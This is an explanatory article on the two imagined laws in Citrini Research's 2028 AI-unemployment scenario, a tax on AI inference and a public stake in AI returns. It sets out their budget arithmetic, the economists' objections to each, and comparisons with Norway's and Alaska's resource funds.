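# The policy ideas in Citrini Research's 2028 scenario and how they were received

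## The 2028 scenario and the budget problem it describes

On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a fictional economic memo about artificial intelligence. The memo is dated 30 June 2028 and describes the previous two years, in which AI became steadily more capable, companies replaced office workers with it, and the United States slid into mass unemployment and a financial crisis. By the end, politicians in Washington are arguing over two proposed laws. One would pay displaced workers partly out of a tax on running AI models, and the other would give the public a claim on the returns from AI infrastructure. Both rest on an argument about the federal budget that makes sense only within the story.

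Brady (2026), writing in Fortune, names the co-authors as James van Geelen, Citrini's founder, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur. According to Citrini, Shah posed the question, the two sides worked out an answer together, and Citrini wrote the memo while Shah wrote two companion essays. The preface calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction". Its stated purpose is to model a possibility that other analysts have explored too little, and the authors hope it leaves readers better prepared for "left tail risks", the finance term for unlikely and very bad outcomes. In a closing note, they say they are certain that some of the scenario will not happen, and equally certain that machine intelligence will keep accelerating.

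### Ghost GDP and the displacement spiral

The scenario begins with layoffs in early 2026 that raise profit margins. Share prices climb, and by October the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, is close to 8,000. Output per hour of work grows at rates last seen in the 1950s. Companies reinvest their record profits in computing power.

The problem is who receives the income. In Citrini's example, a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota produces what 10,000 office workers in Manhattan used to produce. That output still counts towards gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, but chips don't buy consumer goods. Citrini calls this "ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but does not reach households as income. The term can mislead, because every dollar of output in the national accounts is also somebody's income. In the scenario,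 that income goes to the owners of computing power and the shareholders of AI companies, and much of it is spent on more computing power.

A loop then starts, which Citrini calls the "human intelligence displacement spiral". As AI improves, firms need fewer office staff and lay people off. Those people spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose sales and their margins narrow. To protect their margins, these companies buy more AI and lay off more of their own staff, and their spending helps to pay for better AI. An ordinary recession tends to correct its own cause. For example, when builders put up too many houses, construction slows, interest rates fall, and construction picks up again. Citrini sees no such correction here, since weak sales give a firm more reason to replace people with AI.

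The scenario uses an imagined bad quarter at ServiceNow, a real software company, to show the loop inside a single business. ServiceNow charges customers for each employee who uses its product, so when those customers cut 15% of their staff, they cancel 15% of their licences. ServiceNow then dismisses 15% of its own workforce and spends the savings on the technology that is undercutting it.

In Citrini's 2028 scenario, the AI boom continues as the wider economy shrinks, and chip makers still report record revenue, because companies can spend more on AI while cutting their total spending. In one example, a company that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total bill has dropped from $105 million to $90 million. The company's workers have lost $30 million in pay, half of which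 has gone to AI suppliers and half of which the company has kept.

The effect on spending is large because the people who lose their jobs are well paid. Citrini puts the top 10% of American earners at more than half of all consumer spending, and white-collar workers at about 75% of discretionary (non-essential) spending. It then supposes that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. If 2% of white-collar workers, with average spending for their group, stopped discretionary spending altogether, the total would fall by only 1.5%. The rest has to come from job losses among the highest earners or from caution among people who still have jobs. Citrini does describe professionals who save more because they think they may be next. Some of the workers who lose their jobs take service and gig work, which pushes down pay there too.

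The damage then spreads to lenders. Private funds have lent heavily to software companies on the assumption that subscription revenue would continue, partly with the savings of people who hold annuities with life insurers. When the software companies default, the insurers come under pressure to raise capital or sell assets. The mortgage market, worth about $13 trillion, is also exposed. Its loans were sound when the banks made them, but the professionals who were its safest borrowers are now losing their salaries.

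In the scenario, unemployment is 10.2% by June 2028 and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. The country has been in recession since the second quarter of 2027, which is slightly at odds with the idea of ghost GDP, because by then measured output is falling too and the problem is no longer only who receives it. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities disputed the whole chain of events in a rebuttal that Fortune (2026) reported within the week.

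### The market reaction

The social media post that launched the memo drew 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). On Monday 23 February, the first trading day after publication, the S&P 500 closed down 1%, the Nasdaq 1.1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7% (821.91 points). The Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026), which reports these figures, links the fall to new tariffs from President Trump as well as to fears about AI. Companies that Citrini had named did worse than the market. Vlastelica and Ford, in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade as IBM drops most*, reported losses of at least 6% at DoorDash, American Express, KKR and Blackstone. IBM fell 13%, its worst day since 2000, but for a separate reason. The AI company Anthropic had announced that its coding tool could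 help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM machines. On Tuesday the S&P 500 rose 0.8%, recovering nearly three-quarters of Monday's loss, according to the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 2/24/2026* (2026). The memo clearly moved some share prices, but nobody can say how much of Monday's fall it caused.

### Why the story ends in a budget problem

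A tax base is what a government taxes, such as wages, profits or sales. Citrini describes the federal government's base as "essentially a tax on human time," since people work, firms pay them, and the government takes a share. The description is broadly fair. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) for April, federal receipts from October to April came to $3.32 trillion. Individual income and payroll taxes rose by $132 billion, or 5%, which implies that they supplied roughly four-fifths of the total. Individuals also pay income tax on dividends, interest and capital gains, but taxes on wages are the largest part.

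The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay. In Citrini's figures, it fell from 64% in 1974 to 56% in 2024. In the scenario, it then drops to 46% in four years. If the economy stayed the same size, that drop would mean that workers as a group earned about 18% less and owners of capital received the difference.

When income shifts from workers to owners of capital, tax revenue falls even if total income stays the same, because the tax system takes more from a dollar of wages than from a dollar of capital income. Suppose, with rates chosen only for illustration, that the government collects 25% of labour income and 10% of capital income. In an economy of 100, a labour share of 56% yields 14 from labour and 4.4 from capital, or 18.4 in all. At a labour share of 46%, the yield is 11.5 plus 5.4, or 16.9, so revenue falls by 8% although output has not changed. The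 argument depends on the gap between the rates, since revenue would not change if they were equal. That gap is why both imagined laws would raise money from capital.

In the memo, federal receipts in early 2028 run 12% below the baseline of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates for Congress what the government will collect and spend if current laws stay in place. The gap is larger than the 8% in the example above, but a recession would widen it, and so would the income tax, which takes a higher percentage from higher salaries. The memo gives the example of a product manager who earned $180,000 at the software company Salesforce, was laid off, searched for work for six months, and now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. This worker's income has fallen by three-quarters, and the income tax on it has fallen by more.

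Actual federal receipts showed no such shortfall by the autumn of 2026. The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) puts receipts for the eleven months to August at $4.8 trillion, up 3% on the year before. A 12% shortfall on that sum would be about $580 billion. The mix of receipts also moved in the opposite direction from the scenario. The CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* for May (2026) reported that individual income and payroll taxes were growing while corporate income taxes fell. Revenue in October 2026 was $36 billion lower than a year earlier, according to Rainey's *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year* (2026), but one month is too little to show a trend.

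In Citrini's scenario, the government's revenue falls while it has to spend more on transfers, which are payments to households that are not in exchange for work or goods, such as unemployment benefit. Every recession lowers revenue and raises transfer spending, but both normally recover when people go back to work. In the scenario, people stay out of work or return at a fraction of their old pay, so the government must keep sending more money to households while collecting less from them.

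Citrini Research does not think the United States would default, because it borrows in a currency that it issues itself. It worries about default by the states, which cannot print dollars and many of which depend on income tax. The scenario does not rule out federal borrowing, which pays for part of the first imagined law. But it says that the large deficits of the COVID-19 pandemic, at about 15% of GDP, were tolerable because everyone understood them to be temporary. The real government would also start from a weak position. By November 2026, as Rainey reported, federal debt held by the public had grown larger than the economy.

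### Why rate cuts and unemployment benefits fall short

The usual first response to a recession is for the central bank to cut interest rates. Borrowing becomes cheaper, households and firms spend more, and firms hire to meet the extra demand. Citrini accepts that rate cuts and central-bank bond purchases can calm the financial side of the crisis, but in its scenario they don't revive hiring. A firm with new orders has no reason to hire a product manager at $180,000 a year when an AI agent does the same work for $200 a month.

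Two days after the memo appeared, US Federal Reserve governor Cook reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, Cook (2026) warned that the Fed might not be able to reduce unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation, and suggested that education and workforce policy might suit the problem better. Cook was considering a boom, with strong growth and little spare capacity even as some people lose their jobs. The memo describes a deflationary slump with too little spending, where the danger of inflation would be much smaller. Rate cuts would probably do more good in that slump than Citrini allows, at least for jobs that AI cannot do. Citrini is more convincing on the narrower point that cheap credit would not bring back the particular jobs AI had taken.

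Unemployment benefit fails for a related reason. It is an automatic stabiliser, a programme that pays out more in a downturn without any new law, and it is designed for people who will soon find comparable work. In earlier waves of automation, most people eventually did. Citrini thinks AI is different because it keeps improving at the very tasks displaced workers would turn to next. After six months, the former product manager has a job, so a scheme for people without work offers little help, although most of the old salary is gone for good. Axios doubted that Washington would respond as weakly as it does in the scenario, but a larger or longer benefit would still need funding from something other than the shrinking wage bill.

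The scenario imagines two laws to address this budget problem. The Transition Economy Act would tax the computing power that companies use for inference, which means running a trained AI model to produce answers or actions. Models read and write in tokens, small units of text or data, and AI companies usually bill by the token. In the scenario, the median American uses 400,000 tokens a day by March 2027, ten times as many as at the end of 2026, so this tax base grows as wages shrink. The Shared AI Prosperity Act would instead give the public a share of what the AI infrastructure earns.

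## The Transition Economy Act: payments to displaced workers and a tax on running AI

Citrini Research describes the Transition Economy Act in one sentence. By June 2028 in the scenario, the administration is considering a bipartisan framework of direct transfers to displaced workers, funded by borrowing and a tax on "AI inference compute". The right calls the transfers Marxism and warns that taxing computing power would hand the lead in AI to China. The left suspects that the big AI companies would help write the tax to their own advantage. Congress has passed nothing when the memo ends.

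Citrini leaves most of the law unspecified. It gives no tax rate and doesn't say whether the owner of the chips, the AI company or the customer would pay. It also doesn't specify the size or duration of the payments, the split between tax and borrowing, or who counts as a "displaced worker". If the law covers only people without work, the former product manager who now drives for Uber gets nothing, which is the same gap that unemployment benefit has. If it covers everyone whose pay has fallen, officials would have to decide when AI was the cause, and whether to count gig workers who never lost a job but earn less because laid-off professionals now compete with them.

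The one precise part is the word "inference", which leaves the training of models untaxed.

### Chip-hours, tokens or spending

A tax needs a base that officials can check against records. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, also distinguish the taxpayer, who owes the tax, from the remitter, who files the return and sends the money. With a sales tax, the shop remits the tax its customers pay. For AI, the choice of base largely determines who remits the tax.

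The most direct reading of "inference compute" is chip-hours, the time that AI chips spend running models. The data centre operator would remit the tax, since it knows which chips it has and how long they run. But a newer chip does more work in an hour, so the tax per task would fall with every upgrade. Charging for each calculation (a floating-point operation, or FLOP) would fix that, but the tax per task would still fall if models needed fewer calculations. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes code for a website. If engineers find a way to produce the same code with half the calculations, the tax halves, although the code replaces just as much human work.

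The chips that run AI also train models and render video games. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, expects any legal definition of taxable computing to be either so narrow that firms avoid the tax by relabelling what they do, or so broad that it covers everything with a processor. That may be too pessimistic about the large cloud companies, which, as Irwin and colleagues point out, already record whether a customer is training a model or running one. The tax would be harder to collect on the scenario's AI agents that can run on people's own phones and laptops, because no data-centre operator would be involved to remit it.

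Tokens are closer to what customers buy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge developers a simple price per token, according to Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, so they already count tokens and could remit the tax. But each company also writes its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer that cut text into larger pieces would lower the tax without changing anything else. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, attributes this objection to Dave Friedman, who was replying to investor Mark Cuban's proposal for a federal charge on each token.

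Friedman also objected that prices fall too fast for a fixed charge. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, put the total fall in the price of machine intelligence at roughly a thousandfold. A charge of $1 per million tokens would be a 10% tax on a model that sells for $10 per million, but a 1,000% tax if the price dropped to 10 cents. Prices also vary between models on any one day. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the range at about a hundredfold, so a flat charge would be a much higher percentage tax on cheap models than on expensive ones.

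A tax set as a percentage of what customers spend on AI services, which the seller would remit, avoids both problems because it moves with the price. But firms would escape it by changing what appears on the invoice. A software company could fold its AI features into a general subscription and declare that the AI part was worth very little. A bank could download an open model, which anyone may copy and run, and use it on its own machines without buying any AI service. Tax revenue would also shrink without any evasion. Demirer and colleagues find that open models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones, so a customer who switches cuts a $20 tax bill to $2.

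| Tax base | Who would remit the tax | How firms could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Data-centre operator | Use servers abroad, switch to faster chips, or run small models on phones and laptops |
| Tokens | AI company that runs the model | Change the tokenizer, under-report the count, or host an open model in-house |
| Spending on AI services | Seller of the service | Bundle AI with other products, host an open model in-house, or buy through a foreign subsidiary |

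Spending looks like the best of these bases, mainly because tax offices already know how to check invoices.

### Enforcement, and taxing AI where people use it

Irwin and colleagues, engineers at Oxford, propose a tax on spending that they call a token tax. The AI company would pay a percentage, such as 10%, of what it bills for tokens. Companies below a certain revenue would be exempt.

Their main worry is that AI companies would tell the government about fewer tokens than they had sold. A company can split the same text into tokens in several valid ways. It can secretly run a cheaper model than the one the customer chose, or conceal the "reasoning" tokens that many models produce before their visible answer. The plan therefore uses the cloud company that runs the model as an independent check, in three stages:

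1. The cloud company counts tokens from the outside, without access to the model's inner workings, and the tax office compares this count with the AI company's return.
2. If the count proves unreliable, the tax office charges a norm rate, based on average use for that type of model and language. The idea comes from Norway's taxation of oil.
3. As a last resort, the AI company must show an auditor how the model generates its output, so that the auditor can confirm the count directly.

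Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has yet solved the technical problems in the first two stages. A government that adopted the tax today would therefore have to begin with the last resort, which is the hardest to write into law because it exposes the companies' intellectual property.

Much of this system seems unnecessary for a percentage tax. If a customer pays $1 million for AI services, a 10% tax comes to $100,000 regardless of the number of tokens, and an ordinary auditor can check both parties' accounts for the payment. Token counts matter more for a fixed charge per token, or when a company sells AI and other products in one package. The plan is also weak where an AI company owns its data centres, as Google does. Irwin and colleagues would impose the same duties on the combined company, which would then be checking itself. When a firm runs an open model on its own machines, no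 cloud company is involved. For this case they suggest research into an international register of advanced chips, but this would not cover the phones and laptops that run AI in the scenario.

Their argument about where to collect the tax is stronger. A tax on data centres encourages companies to run their models in whichever country taxes them least. Taxing the customer's bill instead would remove that incentive, because a customer in Greece or Argentina would owe the same amount wherever the chips are. Countries without AI companies of their own would also collect some revenue when AI displaces their workers.

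Wossnig's simulation gives a compatible result. In a country that imports its AI, such as the United Kingdom, taxes on corporate profits, robots, computing or tokens largely miss foreign owners' profits from their models. Only a levy on AI revenue earned in the country, or on payments leaving it, reaches that money. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, and the United States is in a different position because most of the leading companies are based there. The larger obstacle for importing countries may be political, because the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its technology companies' digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries would have to act together.

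### How much money the tax would raise

If AI left ten million more people unemployed and the government paid each of them $40,000 a year, the payments would cost $400 billion a year. The scenario's unemployment rate of 10.2% would mean about ten million more unemployed people, given a US labour force of about 170 million and a starting rate a little above 4%.

Now suppose that customers spend $100 billion a year on AI services, that the government adds a 20% tax, and that sellers pass all of it on in their prices. If nobody changes their behaviour, the tax raises $20 billion. But people usually buy less of something when its price rises. Economists measure the response by its elasticity, here called e. If e is 1, a price rise of 1% reduces purchases by about 1%. With Q₀ for sales before the tax, t for the tax rate and Q for the sales that remain (not counting the tax itself), a standard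 formula is:

Q = Q₀ × (1 + t)^(−e)

Tax revenue is then t × Q. If e is 1, a 20% tax reduces sales to $83.3 billion and raises $16.7 billion. If e is 2, sales fall to $69.4 billion and the tax raises $13.9 billion.

There is little evidence on the value of e. An earlier version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated short-run elasticities just above 1, which would put revenue slightly below $16.7 billion. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models, describes demand as inelastic overall, although hobbyists and some developers favor the cheapest models. Inelastic demand would put revenue nearer $20 billion.

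Even $20 billion would cover only 5% of the $400 billion cost. To raise the full amount at a 20% rate, the government would need $2 trillion of taxed sales after customers have cut back, which is twenty times the market in the example. A higher rate would not raise enough from a $100 billion market either. If e is 1, revenue grows with the rate but always stays below $100 billion. If e is 2, revenue peaks at $25 billion when the tax is 100% and falls at higher rates.

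At the scenario's own prices, a tax on running AI would raise far less than the payments to displaced workers would cost. The AI agent that replaces the product manager costs $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. A 20% tax on that agent raises $480 a year, while the payment to one displaced worker in the example is $40,000. The tax raises little because the agent is so cheap, which is also why AI displaces workers in the scenario.

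The market could grow. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (Cato Institute, 2026), Michel cites an optimistic projection of $1.4 trillion in AI spending in 2027 and points out that even a 100% tax on it would not cover the federal deficit. The deficit seems the wrong comparison, since this law only has to pay for the transfers. A 20% tax on $1.4 trillion would raise $280 billion, or 70% of the cost in the example, if nobody cut back on AI spending. However, the projection probably includes chips and buildings as well as inference. Unless sales of inference alone reached trillions of dollars, borrowing would have to cover most of the transfers, which is presumably why the imagined law relies on both borrowing and the tax.

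### Why economists advise against taxing inputs

In most business uses, AI is an input, something a firm buys to make something else. In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government that can tax what consumers buy should not tax the inputs firms use. However much the government wants to raise or redistribute, it does better to let firms produce in the cheapest way and collect taxes afterwards. This production-efficiency result assumes competitive markets and a government that can tax every final product and any pure profit.

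If a task costs a firm $100 with AI and $110 without it, a 20% tax raises the cost of the AI method to $120, so the firm chooses the $110 method. The economy uses an extra $10 of resources to get the same result, and the government collects nothing. With a 5% tax, the AI method would cost $105, so the firm would stay with AI and the government would collect $5 without any waste.

A tax on running AI does damage on tasks where AI costs nearly as much as the alternative. An employer who can replace a $180,000 manager with a $2,400 agent will do so even if a tax multiplies the agent's price by ten, so the tax wastes nothing in that case. But a rate high enough to raise serious money from that employer would also apply to every task where AI is only slightly better than the alternative, and employers would stop using AI for those tasks.

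A tax on business purchases can also pile up from one firm to the next. Suppose an AI company sells $100 of inference to a software firm and adds $20 of tax. The software firm puts in $80 of its own work and sells the resulting tool to an accountancy firm for $200, plus $40 of tax. The government has collected $60 on costs of $180, a rate of 33%. A single company that did both jobs would owe only $36, so the tax gives firms a reason to merge.

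Albrecht sees the same fault in tariffs on car parts and concludes that a compute tax is about as bad as a tax can be. Albrecht also thinks it would discourage investment in data centres and that workers would bear much of the cost through lower wages. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) takes worker displacement much more seriously, but it too compares a tax on computing power to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution.

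### The taxes that workers already pay

Defenders of the tax reply that the government already skews the employer's choice by taxing wages more heavily than software. Irwin and colleagues make this argument, as does the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson. PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026) reports that Brynjolfsson told the Wall Street Journal that companies that replace workers with machines pay less tax in total.

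The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that labour is taxed at around 25%, and equipment and software at closer to 5%. If the $110 method in the example is a human worker, $27.50 of the cost is tax and the worker keeps $82.50. Of the $100 that the AI method costs, $5 is tax and $95 pays for chips, power and engineering. The firm picks the AI, although the worker would have done the job for less than the AI costs before tax. On this reading, a 20% tax on AI corrects a bias in the existing taxes.

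That depends on what the worker does next. A worker who soon finds another job at $110 produces that much value there and keeps paying tax. Replacing this worker with $100 of AI was therefore a real saving despite the tax on wages, and the production-efficiency result holds. If the worker stays idle, the economy gets nothing for the AI's cost and the government loses the $27.50. The reply is therefore much stronger in the scenario, where many people never return to comparable work, than in an economy close to full employment.

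Michel rejects the 25% and 5% estimates. Firms deduct wages from their profits in the year they pay them, and since 2025 they have been able to do the same with equipment. Michel argues that the estimates count this equal treatment as an advantage for machines, and instead cites an average federal tax rate of 17% on labour and rates between the mid-20s and mid-30s on investment. If those figures are closer to the truth, the tax system doesn't favour machines, so there is no such bias for a new tax to correct. If there is a bias, lowering taxes on labour, as Brynjolfsson suggests, would remove it more directly, but it would also reduce revenue for a government already short of money.

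Other economists defend the tax as a way to prevent layoffs. Faivre and Cen cite Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue that when a firm lays off staff, other firms lose customers, and that the firm ignores this loss when it decides. This is close to the scenario's displacement spiral, and a tax on automation would make firms bear the cost. *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by Korinek and Lockwood, describes a related result by Korinek and Stiglitz. A government may do better to discourage technology that replaces labour when it is costly to compensate the losers afterwards, although this stops working once labour has lost most of its value. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that taxing AI becomes optimal when people in cognitive jobs start to consider manual ones. This has already happened in the scenario, where a former product manager drives for Uber.

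These arguments fit the scenario well, but a tax that deters firms from replacing workers would not fund the transfers, because it collects nothing from firms that keep their staff. It would instead help the budget by reducing the number of people who need support.

### Taxing consumers instead of firms

Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens at the retail level and exempt sales between businesses, so a household with a chatbot subscription would pay the tax but a factory or laboratory would not. Governments with a value-added tax already distinguish between these two kinds of sale. Irwin and colleagues adopt the same exemption.

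The exemption removes the $10 of waste, because firms again choose between $100 and $110. But it also removes most of what the imagined law sets out to tax, since the AI agents that replace employees in the scenario would all be exempt. This fits poorly with Irwin and colleagues' defence of the tax as a way to stop favouring machines over workers, because the exemption spares employers who choose machines.

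Taxing household use alone would also raise little. The scenario's median American uses 400,000 tokens a day, or 146 million a year. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, that is $146 per person, or about $50 billion for a population of 340 million. A 20% tax would raise about $10 billion, one-fortieth of the $400 billion. Heavy users would raise the total, and a further fall in prices would lower it.

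Albrecht remarks that a token tax with a business exemption is an ordinary sales tax on consumer AI services. Korinek and Lockwood would probably agree, since they want taxes on consumption in general to raise more of the revenue as wages shrink. Those taxes would have a far larger base. They put consumption at about two-thirds of income, or roughly $20 trillion in a $30 trillion economy, so a 2% tax on all of it would raise the whole $400 billion. Such a tax needs no definition of AI, and the owners of AI companies would pay it when they spend their profits. A displaced worker who spent the full $40,000 would pay about $800 of it back.

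In the scenario, however, companies put their record profits into more computing power while consumer spending falls. Korinek and Lockwood think compute taxes become useful mainly at a later stage, when AI systems use much of what they produce and people consume little of it. The scenario's economy has moved some way in that direction by June 2028, although people still own and run the companies, so the case against a compute tax is weaker there. A consumption tax would still tax the reinvested profits if the owners eventually spent them, but displaced workers need the money now, so the government would have to borrow in the meantime.

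### Useful applications and work abroad

Restrepo helped produce the estimate that labour is taxed at 25% and software at 5%, but is wary of a compute tax. Restrepo told the Wall Street Journal, according to PYMNTS, that a tax on all computing would also slow AI's existing uses in drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. The Reason Foundation argues in *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* that governments tax cigarettes to reduce smoking, but computing is not a vice, and less of it across the board would hurt productivity. ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, expects in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) that higher costs would discourage smaller firms most.

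The tax does more harm where inference makes up more of an application's cost. If inference is 2% of the cost of developing a drug, a 20% tax adds 0.4%, and few projects would stop. *State of AI* also finds that businesses will pay high prices for a model when the task is critical. A small company that spends half its budget on inference, however, would see its costs rise by 10%. ITIF's concern about small firms therefore seems better founded than the fear for drug research. Congress could exempt particular uses, but Albrecht warns that every exemption would attract lobbyists, much as the left fears in the scenario.

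The Reason Foundation also thinks it is too early to redesign the tax code for job losses that may never happen. That is a reasonable objection to passing such a tax in 2026, but it is weaker against the imagined law, which Congress would be debating with unemployment above 10%.

The other common fear is that the tax would drive work abroad. ITIF names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as places that already attract data centres or want to. A tax on chip-hours in the United States would speed this up, because an American company could send its requests to a server in Mexico and get the same answers without the tax. Wossnig reports Friedman's argument that a tax on domestic providers amounts to a subsidy for foreign ones. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a survey of proposals, concludes that taxes on capital would often need international cooperation,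 and that without it technology companies would use tax havens.

A tax on the customer's bill closes much of this gap, since the American company would owe the same amount on answers from Mexico. But a foreign AI company with no office in the United States might not pay, and a multinational could avoid the tax by having its Irish subsidiary buy the AI and pass on the results.

Albrecht gives the example of companies moving their training runs to Canada or the Gulf states, but a tax on inference would affect training only indirectly, because AI companies that sold less inference would have less money to spend on new models. If the tax were charged on the customer's bill, American AI companies would not owe it on sales abroad, so they could compete there with Chinese companies on equal terms. The warning about handing the lead to China therefore applies mainly to a tax on chips in American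 data centres. The phrase "AI inference compute" suggests a tax of that kind, but Citrini never says where the chips would have to be.

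## The Shared AI Prosperity Act: a public claim on the returns from AI infrastructure

The second imagined law, the Shared AI Prosperity Act, would go further than a tax on running AI. It would entitle the public to part of what the "intelligence infrastructure" earns, in a form that Citrini Research places partway between a royalty on AI's output and a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). Dividends would pay for transfers to households. Citrini doesn't say how large the claim would be, how the government would acquire it, or whether the money would go to every household or only to those that had lost income to AI.

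Citrini calls the Shared AI Prosperity Act the most radical proposal under consideration but doesn't say why. The reason is probably that the law would change who owns AI's income. A tax on inference would leave the chips, models and profits privately owned, and Congress could repeal it once the job market recovered. A public claim on returns has no natural end date and would grow with the industry. It would also address ghost GDP more directly, since some of that output would reach households as income if the public were a part owner.

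In the scenario, the right calls transfers and redistribution Marxism. The charge fits this law better than the first, because the state might end up owning part of an industry. Lobbyists for private companies fill the media with warnings about a slippery slope. Citrini doesn't say what they fear, but presumably it is a larger public share of AI or similar claims on other industries. Fiscal hawks say the deficits are unsustainable, and doves answer that governments cut spending too early after the 2008 financial crisis. The coming presidential election hardens all these positions. A protest movement called Occupy Silicon Valley blocks the entrances to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks.

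The hawks' complaint applies more to the Transition Economy Act, which relies on borrowing. A royalty would require no borrowing, but a fund might require a lot, depending on how it acquired its shares.

### A share of profit or a charge on sales

A stake makes the public a part-owner, so it earns money only when the company makes a profit, whereas a royalty is due from the first sale. The table compares a 5% stake with a 5% royalty for an AI company with sales of $100 billion a year, assuming that the company distributes all its profit and ignoring other taxes.

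| Company's costs | Profit before any royalty | Public income from a 5% stake | Public income from a 5% royalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $40 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| $97 billion | $3 billion | $0.15 billion | $5 billion |
| $110 billion | Loss of $10 billion | Nothing | $5 billion |

When costs are $97 billion, the royalty turns a $3 billion profit into a $2 billion loss. The company would have to raise its prices or drop its least profitable customers. Such a royalty is in effect a tax on AI services, with the faults that economists find in taxes on business inputs. A stake distorts less, because a service that earns $3 is still worth selling if the public gets 15 cents of it.

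But a profitable company doesn't have to pay its shareholders anything. If it reinvested its profits, as companies do in the scenario, the government's stake might rise in value without producing any cash. To pay households, the government would have to sell some of its shares each year.

The value of a public stake would also fall with share prices. If a $1 trillion stake lost 38%, as the S&P 500 does in Citrini's scenario, it would be worth $620 billion, and an annual payout of 4% would drop from $40 billion to about $25 billion just as more people needed help. AI shares might hold up better than the index, since the AI boom continues in the scenario.

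Ordinary shares usually carry votes, so a stake could also give the government a say in how an AI company behaves, while a royalty gives it only money.

### What would have to grow to replace a wage

The $40 billion from a $1 trillion stake comes to about $118 a year for each of 340 million people. A 5% royalty on $100 billion of sales raises $5 billion, or about $15 each. The stake raises more mainly because it is ten times the size of the sales. The British magazine Prospect suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could each be worth $1 trillion or more when they go public, so a stake of that size might mean all of one company or half of each.

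If the money went only to the ten million extra unemployed people in the scenario, the stake would pay them $4,000 each and the royalty $500. To pay each of them $40,000, the government would need a stake of $10 trillion or royalties on $8 trillion of AI sales. Giving everybody an income of $40,000 would take a stake of $340 trillion ($1 million per person) or royalties on $272 trillion of AI sales, roughly nine times the size of the US economy.

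American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, and Prospect argues that replacing even a small part of that would soon cost more than an AI boom could provide. In a $30 trillion economy, though, the scenario's ten-point fall in the labour share moves $3 trillion a year from workers to owners. Paying $400 billion to displaced workers would take about 13% of that. The sum is large but not absurd, provided that the public already has its claim when the shift happens. A claim on today's much smaller industry would have to grow as the industry does.

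### Norway and Alaska

Norway runs the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world. According to Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues*, the Norwegian government expected 656 billion kroner (about $70 billion) from oil and gas for 2025, including 373 billion from taxes, 239 billion from the state's direct stakes in oil and gas fields, and 35 billion in dividends from the oil company Equinor. Nearly all of this depends on profit, which puts Norway close to the ownership end of Citrini's range. Even the main tax works a little like an ownership stake, because the state takes 78% of each extra krone of oil profit and collects less when profits fall.

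The money then goes into a fund that buys shares, bonds and property. The fund held 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), or about $2.3 trillion in Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026). It doesn't send cheques to citizens. Norwegian governments aim to spend about 3% of its value a year, which the IMF describes as the fund's expected long-run return after inflation. In 2026 they are spending 579 billion kroner, or 2.7% of the fund, according to *The Revised National Budget* from the Norwegian government. That covers more than a quarter of public spending.

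Prospect puts Norway's fund at more than $390,000 per Norwegian, so spending 2.7% of it a year provides public services worth about $10,500 per person. A US fund with as much money per person would hold about $133 trillion. Spending it at the same rate would pay each person only about a quarter of a $40,000 income.

Alaska's system is closer to the one Citrini describes, since it combines a royalty with a fund. The state constitution requires at least 25% of mineral royalties to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund, and a later statute raises this to 50% for newer leases. The fund invests the money and was worth $89.3 billion in April 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. Each year the state may withdraw up to 5% of the fund's average value over five earlier years, which comes to $4.0 billion for fiscal year 2027.

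Most of the withdrawal pays for state services. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reported that the dividend of $1,000 a person was expected to cost $685 million. That is about 18% of that year's withdrawal. The legislature sets the amount, which has varied widely. Alaskans received more than $3,000 in 2022, including a one-off payment for energy costs. They received $1,200 in 2026, including $200 for energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The Juneau Empire notes that since 2020 the legislature has approved larger dividends in election years. Because the amount varies, a household could not plan around the dividend as it would around a salary.

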